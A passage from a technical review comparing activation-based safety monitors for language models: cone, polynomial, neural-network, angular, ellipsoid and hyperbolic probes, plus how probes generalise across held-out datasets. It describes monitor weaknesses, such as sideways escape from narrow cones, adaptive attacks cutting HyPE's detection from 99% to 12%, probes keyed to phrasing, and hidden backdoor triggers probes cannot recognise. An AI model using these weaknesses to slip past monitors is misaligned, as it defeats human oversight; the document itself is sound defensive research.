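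Comparing results from different papers cannot settle the question either, because the studies used different language models and setups. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 83% on BeaverTails for a neural probe with 12.6 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B. The neural networks that Chen and colleagues trained on all the BeaverTails data reached 83 to 84% accuracy, while the weakest shape in the shared test scored 94%. This gap of about 11 points between studies is about seven times the gap between the cone and the polytope.

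### Whether concentrated categories favour cones

Uehara and colleagues propose that a cone helps when a category's unsafe activations point in similar directions. They measure this with κ, the concentration parameter of the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays roughly the part for directions that the normal distribution plays for numbers. Each activation is scaled to a vector x of length 1, and the density is proportional to

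exp(κ μ·x)

where μ is the mean direction. If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. The larger κ is, the more tightly they bunch around μ.

To estimate κ, one averages the unit vectors and takes the length r̄ of the result. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point evenly in all directions. In d dimensions, a standard approximation is

κ ≈ r̄(d − r̄²) / (1 − r̄²)

A large κ need not mean that the activations are tightly clustered, because the formula for κ also includes d. Child abuse had the highest κ on the instruction-tuned model, 15,633. If that value was computed from the 16,384 encoder features, r̄ is about 0.60, and the activations typically lie about 53 degrees from their mean direction.

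On the base model, the rank correlation between κ and the cone's advantage over the polytope was 0.571 (p = 0.041, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.86, 13 categories). On the instruction-tuned model, it was 0.238 (p = 0.46, interval −0.42 to 0.73, 12 categories). Both intervals include zero, the first only barely, and Uehara and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary.

The base model's correlation may instead have arisen simply because the cone was compared with two polytopes that trained badly. The cone's largest gains at high κ were 4.7 points for unethical behaviour and 4.6 for violence, the two categories in which the SAE-started polytope did worst, at 80.6% and 84.5%. For violence, a polytope with a cluster start reached 89.6%, slightly more than the 89.1% that the reported gain implies for the cone. On the instruction-tuned model, where the polytope scored 96.3% and 97.2% in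 the same two categories, the cone was 0.2 points behind in both.

κ is also an odd quantity to expect a relationship with. It describes only the unsafe activations. If safe ones bunch around the same direction, as they would when all activations share a common offset, a high κ says nothing about how easily a cone can separate the two. It also measures directions from the origin, whereas the aperture is an angle at the cone's apex. The learned apertures are no better as a guide. Child abuse and self-harm both ended up with cones of about 50 degrees, but the cone gained 1.7 points in one and nothing in the other.

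### What the comparison did not cover

All the accuracies come from English-language BeaverTails test data that resembles the training data. Uehara and colleagues did not test the cone on other datasets, on kinds of harm missing from the training labels, or against people trying to evade it.

They argue that the cone inherits the polytope's robustness "at the boundary", because a cone of 90 degrees is a half-space. But this argument doesn't cover narrower cones, which are the ones that would justify using a cone instead of a half-space. An attacker has an additional way to escape a narrower cone, because an activation can also leave it sideways. Whether real attacks would do this is an open question.

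The cone's effect on ordinary use is also unknown. Uehara and colleagues tested the polytope on 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. A cone might block fewer helpful prompts, but they left testing this to future work.

### An experiment that would isolate shape

The simplest fair baseline would be the cone's own code with the aperture fixed at 90 degrees. This gives a half-space with a unit normal, trained with the same loss, so the only difference is whether the aperture can change. The cone would have one extra parameter per constraint. For 36 constraints on 16,384 features, that adds a negligible 36 parameters to about 590,000. A slab with a learned lower limit would match the cone's parameter count exactly and still have flat sides. The slab would also show whether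 the cylinder did well because of its second side or its normalised axes.

The encoder should stay frozen so that training cannot change the feature space to suit either shape. Every version also needs the same starting axes, number of constraints (including one) and training examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives a reason to be strict about the amount of data. With 100 curated examples, its learned probe directions were 13 and 20 degrees from the direction between the class means at the two token positions tested, but with 2,000 examples they were 71 and 78 degrees away. Recording how far the cone's axes move would also be useful, because Uehara and colleagues say that training preserves the axes supplied by the autoencoder but report no measurement of this.

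Each version should get the same number of tuning attempts, with settings chosen on validation data by a rule fixed beforehand. Running each version with at least five random seeds would show whether the difference between shapes exceeds the difference between runs. All answers to one question should stay on the same side of the data split, and the test data should include datasets from other sources. Accuracy is a poor final measure because the shapes had such different false positive rates. Comparing the share of unsafe inputs each shape catches at a false positive rate of 1% would be more useful.

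Testing the κ explanation would take many more categories. If the true correlation were 0.4, about midway between the two estimates, an experiment would need around 47 independent categories for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A check that reuses the existing cones would take much less compute. One could widen each trained cone to 90 degrees, keep its axis fixed and refit only the position of the boundary. If accuracy stays the same, the cone's curvature was not contributing to it.

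## Curved, angular and one-class boundaries

A cone has one more parameter than a half-space, its aperture. Polynomial and neural-network probes add hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, so their boundaries can bend in many directions. Other monitors fit a simple shape mainly to safe examples and flag anything too far from them.

### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add squares, cubes and higher powers to a linear probe. Their "truncated polynomial classifier" gives the average activation h of a prompt the score

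score(h) = w₀ + w·h + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·h)^k

where k runs from 2 to the highest degree and r from 1 to R. Each u_kr is a learned direction. The probe measures how far h extends along that direction, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by the weight λ_kr.

A general polynomial needs a separate weight for every product of coordinates. In Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 coordinates, that means 28.9 million weights for products of two coordinates and 155 billion for products of three. The low-rank form above needs only 344,128 parameters for each degree when R is 64, the value Oldfield and colleagues used.

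One squared term can separate the harmful requests at (4, 2) and (−4, −2) in the earlier example from the ordinary ones at (0, 0). The score (3h₁ + 4h₂)² − 100 is 300 for both harmful requests and −100 for the ordinary ones. Two squared terms can enclose a pocket. The score 100 − (3h₁ + 4h₂)² − (4h₁ − 3h₂)², for example, is positive only within 2 units of the origin. Neither a polytope nor a cone could flag only that pocket. But in a real model, 64 squared terms bend the boundary in at most 64 of the 5,376 dimensions, so a second-degree probe of this size cannot fully enclose a pocket.

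Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first, freeze it, fit the squared terms, freeze those, and continue up to the fifth degree. Stopping after the first step gives the ordinary linear probe. When they trained all the degrees together, versions that used only the lower degrees did not work reliably.

Because the terms are trained in this order, the monitor can stop early. It computes the linear score and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid. If the probability lies between τ and 1 − τ, the monitor adds the squared terms and checks again, and so on. With τ = 0.1, it stops as soon as the score is below −2.2 or above 2.2. On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. But if an attacker's prompt gets a very low linear score, the monitor stops before computing the higher-order terms that could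 have corrected the mistake.

The compute saved is also small in absolute terms. The full fifth-degree polynomial takes about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while Gemma-3-27B takes roughly 27 billion per token, so an operator could run the whole polynomial on every prompt with no noticeable increase in compute.

### Results on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They set aside a fifth of its 86,800 training prompts for validation and tested on a separate set of about 1,700. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs. The quadratic probe has no terms above degree two, and the neural network has as many parameters as the full polynomial.

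| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Quadratic, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the test data for three of the models. On Qwen3-30B, its lead of 1.9 points on the validation data shrank to 0.04 on the test data, and the quadratic probe did worse than the linear one. For that model, the curved boundary was a better fit only for data from the training distribution. All the probes lost between 9 and 13 points from validation to test, far more than any change in the boundary's shape recovered.

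The gain on Llama-3.2-3B also depends on the layer. The main comparison used layer 16, chosen from only layers 16 and 20. In a wider search, both probes had their best validation score at layer 12, where the linear probe scored 84.6% on the test data and the polynomial probe 84.8%. The linear probe at layer 12 did slightly better than the polynomial probe at layer 16. In a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B, the polynomial probe had a more consistent advantage, of 0.2 to 0.8 points at each of five layers.

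The clearest evidence for a curved boundary comes from data that Oldfield and colleagues did not train on. They applied the Gemma probes from layer 40 to ToxicChat, where the polynomial probe caught 82% of toxic prompts and falsely flagged 8.0% of non-toxic ones, while the linear probe caught 79% and falsely flagged 12.5%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the polynomial probe caught 90% and the linear probe 85%, both with false positive rates of about 32%. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the linear probe missed two and the polynomial probe missed none.

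This test covers one model at layer 40, which was not the linear probe's best layer. On WildGuardMix, the linear probe scored 86.9% at layer 40 and 88.0% at layer 32. Some of the false alarms reflect different labelling rules. For example, the polynomial probe and a neural-network probe both flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat labels harmless. Oldfield and colleagues consider flagging such requests reasonable, but a monitor that blocked them would frustrate many users.

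### Neural-network probes

A neural-network probe with one hidden layer has the score

score(h) = b + Σ_k a_k ReLU(v_k·h + c_k)

Each term is zero on one side of a flat boundary and changes linearly on the other. The flagged region therefore has flat sides, but neither it nor the safe region has to be convex, unlike a polytope's safe region. The network in the table had 257 such terms for Gemma. It scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the linear probe on three of the four models, and slightly lower than the polynomial on all four. SaP's neural-network baseline was also more accurate than the polytope, but Chen and colleagues tested it on data similar to its training data.

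Developers can choose the curvature and the number of boundaries separately. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) defines probes with raw activations or ReLU features, and with one boundary or several. Its most flexible probe combines ReLU features with 16 boundaries, much like SaP.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that this flexibility cannot help in the worst case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden trigger, and the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones. A neural network can memorise which training inputs contain the trigger, but it cannot recognise the trigger in new inputs, because it would then be an efficient method for telling the function from random. The argument has little bearing on ordinary harmful requests, most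 of which even linear probes can detect.

### Measuring the angle from safe prompts

LatentBiopsy, the method in Llorente-Saguer's *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fits its boundary without harmful examples. It takes the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts from Alpaca and finds the direction c, of length 1, in which they vary most. It then measures the angle between c and each new activation h:

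θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖)

If μ is the average angle for the safe prompts and σ is their standard deviation, the anomaly score for a prompt with angle θ rises with ((θ − μ)/σ)². A threshold on this score allows angles between two limits and flags those outside them. The safe region lies between two cones that share an axis and have their apexes at the origin. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, allowing two standard deviations would classify angles from 37 to 98 degrees as safe.

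Llorente-Saguer tested the method on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 520 more from Alpaca.

| Model | Average angle, safe | Average angle, harmful | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 66.5° | 103.8° | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 67.5° | 103.2° | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 67.3° | 103.2° | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 104.2° | 77.8° | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 101.1° | 75.4° | 0.942 |
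| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 109.1° | 74.5° | 0.937 |

Harmful prompts are farther from c than safe ones in Qwen3.5 (Llorente-Saguer's "outer ring") but closer to it in Qwen2.5 (the "inner ring"). A one-sided cone that flags every angle above 98 degrees would work on the Qwen3.5 models, but on the Qwen2.5 models it would pass typical harmful prompts and flag typical safe ones. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the score has to treat both directions alike.

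However, this reversal may not reflect a real difference between the models. The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so −c is as valid as c, and replacing one with the other changes an angle θ to 180° − θ. If c were reversed in the three Qwen2.5 models, their safe prompts would average 71 to 79 degrees and their harmful ones 102 to 105, much like those in Qwen3.5. A developer could choose the sign that puts the safe average below 90 degrees. Harmful prompts would then lie in the outer ring in all six models, and a one-sided cone would point toward the safe prompts.

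Despite its good AUROC values, the method would have to flag 7 to 13% of safe prompts to catch 90% of the harmful ones. The normal distribution fits the safe angles poorly. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, it implies that fewer than 2% of safe prompts lie farther from the average than a typical harmful prompt, but an AUROC of 0.942 implies about 6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold by counting false alarms on safe prompts, not from the fitted distribution.

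Llorente-Saguer did use the harmful test prompts to choose the layer. This probably had a limited effect, because the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. A bigger concern is that the method may detect a style of prompt rather than harmfulness. The angles of the AdvBench prompts had a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 degrees, which Llorente-Saguer suggests may come from a shared sentence template. The prompts' final punctuation could also contribute, because the method reads the last token and final punctuation almost perfectly separated AdvBench from Alpaca in Llorente-Saguer's other study. The method separated AdvBench perfectly from XSTest's harmless prompts, but those are mostly questions, so this does not rule out either explanation.

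Labelled examples of both classes allow a probe to learn a reference direction that points toward harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learns one for each layer and measures each activation's cosine similarity to it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts had similarities near zero in roughly the first eight layers and about 0.4 or more in late layers, while harmless prompts averaged near zero. A threshold of 0.4 in a late layer would produce a cone-shaped boundary about 66 degrees from the reference direction.

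### Ellipsoids around typical activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from a group's mean μ, relative to how much the group varies in each direction:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ is the group's covariance matrix. All points within a fixed distance form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the direction where the group varies most. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version of this distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. It applies the distance to the change in the last token's activation from one layer to the next, and flags changes that differ too much from those in calibration data.

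*TrajGuard* (2026) instead fits one normal distribution to harmless activations and another to malicious ones, so it needs examples of both. A boundary where the squared distances to the two distributions are equal is defined by a second-degree polynomial, so a quadratic probe of high enough rank can represent it. The boundary is flat if the two groups have the same covariance.

Detectors can perform very differently on the same features. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compared three anomaly detectors on three kinds of attack. An isolation forest, which separates unusual points with random splits, had an average score of 0.938, compared with 0.878 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.814 for a detector based on principal components.

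### A sphere in hyperbolic space

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyPE, a one-class detector for harmful prompts to image generators and image search. HyPE is built on HySAC, a separate text encoder, so it does not read the activations of a monitored language model. The operator must also run HySAC unless the system already uses it.

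HySAC places each prompt in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits branching hierarchies because the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Each point has ordinary coordinates x and one extra coordinate x₀, which satisfies x₀² = 1/K + ‖x‖², where K sets the curvature. Its distance from the centre is

d = arccosh(√K x₀) / √K

and HyPE flags the prompt if d exceeds a learned radius R. This boundary is less exotic than it sounds. The distance increases whenever ‖x‖ increases, so HyPE's rule is equivalent to a threshold on the length of x. With K = 1 and R = 2, it flags every prompt for which ‖x‖ is above 3.63. The region is an ordinary sphere, and any benefit of hyperbolic space has to come from how the encoder arranges the prompts.

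The radius is the only number HyPE learns. Given the distances d₁ to d_n of the safe training prompts, it minimises

½R² + (1/(nν)) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − R)

The first term shrinks the sphere and the second penalises leaving safe prompts outside it. At the minimum, the share of safe prompts outside is about νR. Maljkovic and colleagues chose ν = 0.0325 because it gave the best F1 score on a validation set that included harmful prompts. HySAC had also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the complete system depends on harmful data even though the last step does not.

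HyPE reached an F1 score of 0.98 on test prompts from ViSU, the dataset that supplied its safe training prompts, and 0.95 on a second dataset of paired prompts. On a third, it scored 0.78 because only 68% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It accepted 99% of ordinary image captions from COCO but caught only 66% of the harmful prompts in a subset of the I2P dataset.

To show the value of hyperbolic space, Maljkovic and colleagues fitted a Euclidean sphere to embeddings from CLIP, a standard encoder for text and images. They report an F1 score of 0.66 for the sphere, but the precision and recall they list, 0.08 and 0.96, would give 0.15. Whichever score is correct, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the geometry, because it also replaces an encoder trained to separate safe and unsafe content with CLIP, which was not trained to do so.

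Maljkovic and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the encoder and the radius. As the attack gave more weight to staying inside the sphere, the share of attacks HyPE caught fell from 99% to 12%. They show examples in which the evasive prompts lost much of their harmful meaning, so some of the missed prompts may no longer have been harmful.

### Harmful regions for formal verification

A test can show only that a classifier handled the tested examples. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region that represents harmful content. They trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and defined the regions in each guard's last layer. The activations again come from the guard rather than a monitored model, but each guard ends in a linear score and a sigmoid, so the arithmetic of the proof would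 also work for a linear probe.

Their first kind of region is a box, which limits each coordinate to a range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The lowest linear score inside it is

Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score at this worst corner exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, the earlier probe has w = (3, 4), b = −10 and a threshold of 0. If h₁ is between 3 and 5 and h₂ is between 1 and 3, the worst corner is (3, 1), where the score is 3, so the proof succeeds. If h₁ can be as low as 1, the worst score is −3 and the proof fails.

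Kezins and colleagues fitted boxes to 10,000 toxic texts, after rotating the axes to make the boxes tighter. The proof failed for all three models, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. A single box was bound to fail because it must enclose every text, including some that the models scored at 0.07 or lower. Boxes also contain a lot of empty space in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the corner of a cube is 64 times as far from its centre as the middle of a face, so the worst corner may lie far from any real activation. Despite this empty space, a box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic texts.

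The second kind of region is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several normal distributions. The linear score of a normally distributed activation is also normally distributed, so a formula gives the share of the mixture above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The share estimates how many toxic texts each guard would catch, but doesn't measure its overall performance. GPT-2 had the highest share but was the worst classifier, with an AUROC of 0.823 compared with 0.956 for BERT and 0.994 for Llama. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100% but reduced its precision from 93% to 63%.

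### Cost, inspection and unfamiliar inputs

The counts in the first four rows are for activations with 5,376 coordinates.

| Shape | Numbers to fit | Examples used | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | Safe and harmful; 200 in Llorente-Saguer's main study | Flags everything on one side |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 1,381,889 | Safe and harmful; about 69,000 | The highest power decides |
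| Neural network | 1,382,147 | Safe and harmful; about 69,000 | Score eventually changes linearly |
| Band of angles | 5,378 | 200 safe; harmful ones to choose the layer | Only the direction counts |
| HyPE's sphere | 1, plus the encoder | Safe; harmful ones for the encoder and ν | Flags everything |
| Box | 2 per coordinate, plus the rotation | 10,000 harmful | No guarantee outside the box |

For anyone who already runs the language model, the number of labelled examples matters more than compute. LatentBiopsy's scoring took 0.43 milliseconds per prompt, while running the small model it monitored took 20.7 milliseconds. Oldfield and colleagues have not tested the polynomial with little training data, and expect it to need stronger regularisation to avoid overfitting. A developer with a few hundred examples therefore has no evidence yet that a polynomial would beat a linear probe.

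In a linear probe, coordinate i contributes exactly wᵢhᵢ to the score. A quadratic term can be divided in the same way among pairs of coordinates, which Oldfield and colleagues present as an advantage over neural networks. A request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb had a second-degree score of 18.11, but the pairs they highlight added only 0.005 each. The explanation is exact, but it covers more than 14 million pairs, too many for anyone to read, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for people to interpret.

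The shapes differ most on inputs unlike the training data. Doubling an activation doubles the linear part of a polynomial's score but multiplies the fifth-degree part by 32. When activations are large enough, the fifth-degree part usually decides the result, and because five is odd, the polynomial then flags inputs in one direction and passes those in the opposite direction. Few training examples are that extreme, so training does little to correct this. A one-class sphere or ellipsoid is more predictable because it flags everything far away. This can catch a new kind of attack, but it can also stop a harmless request that is unusual, and it misses harmful requests that look typical. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fits a detector only to safe text, and its mathematical analysis assumes that harmful inputs either fall outside the range of safe ones or are distributed differently within it.

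## Testing a probe on harm categories and wording it was not trained on

A probe usually scores highest on test examples that resemble its training data. Researchers use four kinds of test, and each removes a similarity to the training data that the easier tests keep.

| Test | What is new to the probe | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual examples | Whether the probe recognises harm or only the datasets |
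| Held-out dataset | The dataset's sources, format and style | Whether it can detect a new kind of harm |
| Held-out category | A whole kind of harm | Whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic |
| Matched pairs | Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones | Whether it works on ordinary traffic or against attackers |

A bad result can also be hard to interpret. A probe may fail on a new dataset because the dataset differs from the training data in style, in the kinds of harm it contains or in what its creators count as harmful.

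### Random splits

Testing a probe on a random held-out share of its data shows whether it has done more than memorise its training examples. But when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on many such combinations, and nearly all exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out examples. Naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%, so the test barely distinguishes probes from classifiers based on word counts.

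Probes can also score well on an untrained model. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, mean-difference probes that separate BeaverTails harm categories from Alpaca have an AUROC of roughly 0.9 or more even at the first checkpoint, when the weights are still random. A random network has not learned a concept of harm, but its activations still depend on which words are in the prompt. Rewording the test prompts lowers the AUROC early in training to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but it stays near 1 for violence and privacy violations.

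High benchmark scores are therefore hard to interpret without details of how the data was split. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak and concludes that a model's safety information is linearly separable. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on the same activations would need, so their success does not show that a flat boundary would be enough.

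### Leaving out a dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much random splits overstate performance. The study combined 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some datasets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks (which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training) or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes, such as an email), and others contain ordinary instructions and emails. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, fitted a logistic regression to the rest and tested it on the one left out.

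| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The scores in the second column come from ranking the outputs of many separately fitted probes together. These outputs may be on different scales, so some of the drop may come from pooling them. Accuracy, which avoids this problem, also fell. On each of six datasets with official test sets, the Llama probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower when Fomin removed that dataset from training.

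Detection rates varied widely between datasets. At a threshold that flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught none of them. Reading the last token of the chat template instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but reduced it from 71% to 29% on a set of injections in emails. A developer who doesn't know what the new traffic will look like can't tell which token would work better.

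Classifiers with curved boundaries did not outperform the linear probe. On Llama, the linear probe classified 81.8% of prompts from held-out datasets correctly, compared with 80.1% for a neural network with 512 hidden units and 76.0% for a classifier based on Mahalanobis distances to the two class means.

Activations reveal a lot about where a prompt came from, which is part of the difficulty. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from a single activation 89% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions most useful for this and refitted the probe, its accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that help to detect attacks. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

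Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts among sparse autoencoder features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed sign when one particular dataset was left out of training. Deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale because other features carried much the same information, so an operator cannot fix such a probe by deleting a few suspicious features.

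Despite these losses, probes can outperform text classifiers on some kinds of input. At a stricter threshold, the probe's false positive rate was 3.7%, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%, and the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks (60% against 29%) and injections in external text (53% against 27%). Llama Guard caught more of the direct harmful requests, 97% compared with the probe's 65%.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

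Wang and colleagues found much larger drops with less varied training data. They used Alpaca for harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for harmful ones. They fitted a support vector machine, which leaves as wide a margin as it can between the classes, to the last token's activation in the last layer. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

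| Test data | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training datasets | 99.2–100 | 98.8–99.4 |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–87.6 | 89.0–95.2 |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 10.5–30.5 | 0–7.5 |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12.1–43.4 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were. Sentence form may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would classify most AdvBench prompts as harmless.

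Llorente-Saguer's results fit this explanation. Llorente-Saguer also trained probes on just two datasets, AdvBench and Alpaca, but both contain instructions, and the probes still reached a mean AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply while the AUROC stays high.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by asking GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original test data flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful.

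GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to break the original sentence pattern. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

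The experiments support this conclusion for these probes, with two reservations. First, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words. One example in the instructions replaced "launder money" with "lauder clothes". This can produce odd text, which may have caused some of the errors. Second, the experiments rephrased only the harmless versions, so they do not show whether a harmful request would escape detection if rephrased the same way.

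Changing the type of probe or the layer it read made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also fell to 23–30% on rewritten prompts, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost at least 53 points on AdvBench. On unfamiliar data, the base model did better than the instruction-tuned one in two of three model families, although Wang and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models did slightly better.

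When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The models therefore had the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes did not extract it. The probes' training data did not require this, because no harmless training prompt was phrased like a harmful one.

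### Training on more varied data

McKenzie and colleagues offer the best evidence that better training data can fix much of this. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests. For training data, the team had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write several texts about each. The texts vary in tone, length (about 20 to 200 words), language (English, French, German and Hindi) and form (questions, responses, statements and prompts). The team also used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose label could be guessed from a few words.

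McKenzie and colleagues found that none of these four variations significantly affected accuracy within the synthetic data. The mean AUROC above 0.91 mentioned earlier comes from a harder test on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The probes were trained only on synthetic text, so this result shows that they can transfer to many other kinds of text.

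Probes that pooled all the tokens did best, and the last-token probe consistently did poorly. Wang and colleagues used only the last token, which may have contributed to their worse results.

The test was easier than live traffic in one respect, because McKenzie and colleagues discarded test examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human labels on a sample largely matched GPT-4o's.

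Handwritten prompts exposed weaknesses that the average does not show. Harmful requests scored lower when they used ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering", or came after a harmless request. One prompt, for example, asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street.

Training on labelled examples from deployment helps a probe a great deal. When McKenzie and colleagues continued training on as few as 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, the mean AUROC rose. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model in the comparison. The synthetic data remained useful even when 256 deployment examples were available. An operator would probably gain more from collecting a small sample of real traffic than from searching for a new boundary shape.

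### Leaving out a kind of harm

A probe should detect a new harm category better the closer that category's direction is to the probe's own. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of averaging, that harmful requests lie 3 units from safe ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear probe with a 5% false positive rate then detects 91% of harmful requests in the category it was trained on. It detects 56% in a new category whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first, and 23% if the similarity is 0.3. If the directions are perpendicular, it detects 5%, which equals its false positive rate.

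Shah and colleagues' 55 probes seem to promise excellent transfer, because their directions were nearly parallel. If that reflected a shared representation of harm, a probe trained on any one category would detect the other 54. But the shared Alpaca baseline could make the directions parallel by itself. Suppose every harmful dataset differs from Alpaca by the same style vector g, plus a harm vector specific to its category. If the harm vectors are perpendicular to g and to one another, and g is twice as long as each, two categories' directions have a cosine similarity of

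‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖harm‖²) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

even though the harms have nothing in common.

The words that triggered the probes are further evidence of this. For several categories, Shah and colleagues list the ten words that scored highest in 300 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The lists for weapons at one layer and data theft at another share nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". These words are typical of news reports rather than of text about weapons or data theft.

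The combined classifier also reached only 65% accuracy on two other datasets, HarmBench and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most layers handled the mathematics problems well, but early and late layers missed many HarmBench prompts. Detection was much lower in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so using many facets evidently does not guarantee wide coverage.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a replacement. The replacements were again highly accurate and roughly parallel to one another. The activations therefore contain at least two directions that separate these datasets, so the nearly parallel directions of the original probes do not establish that harm is one-dimensional. The experiment cannot show whether either direction represents harm.

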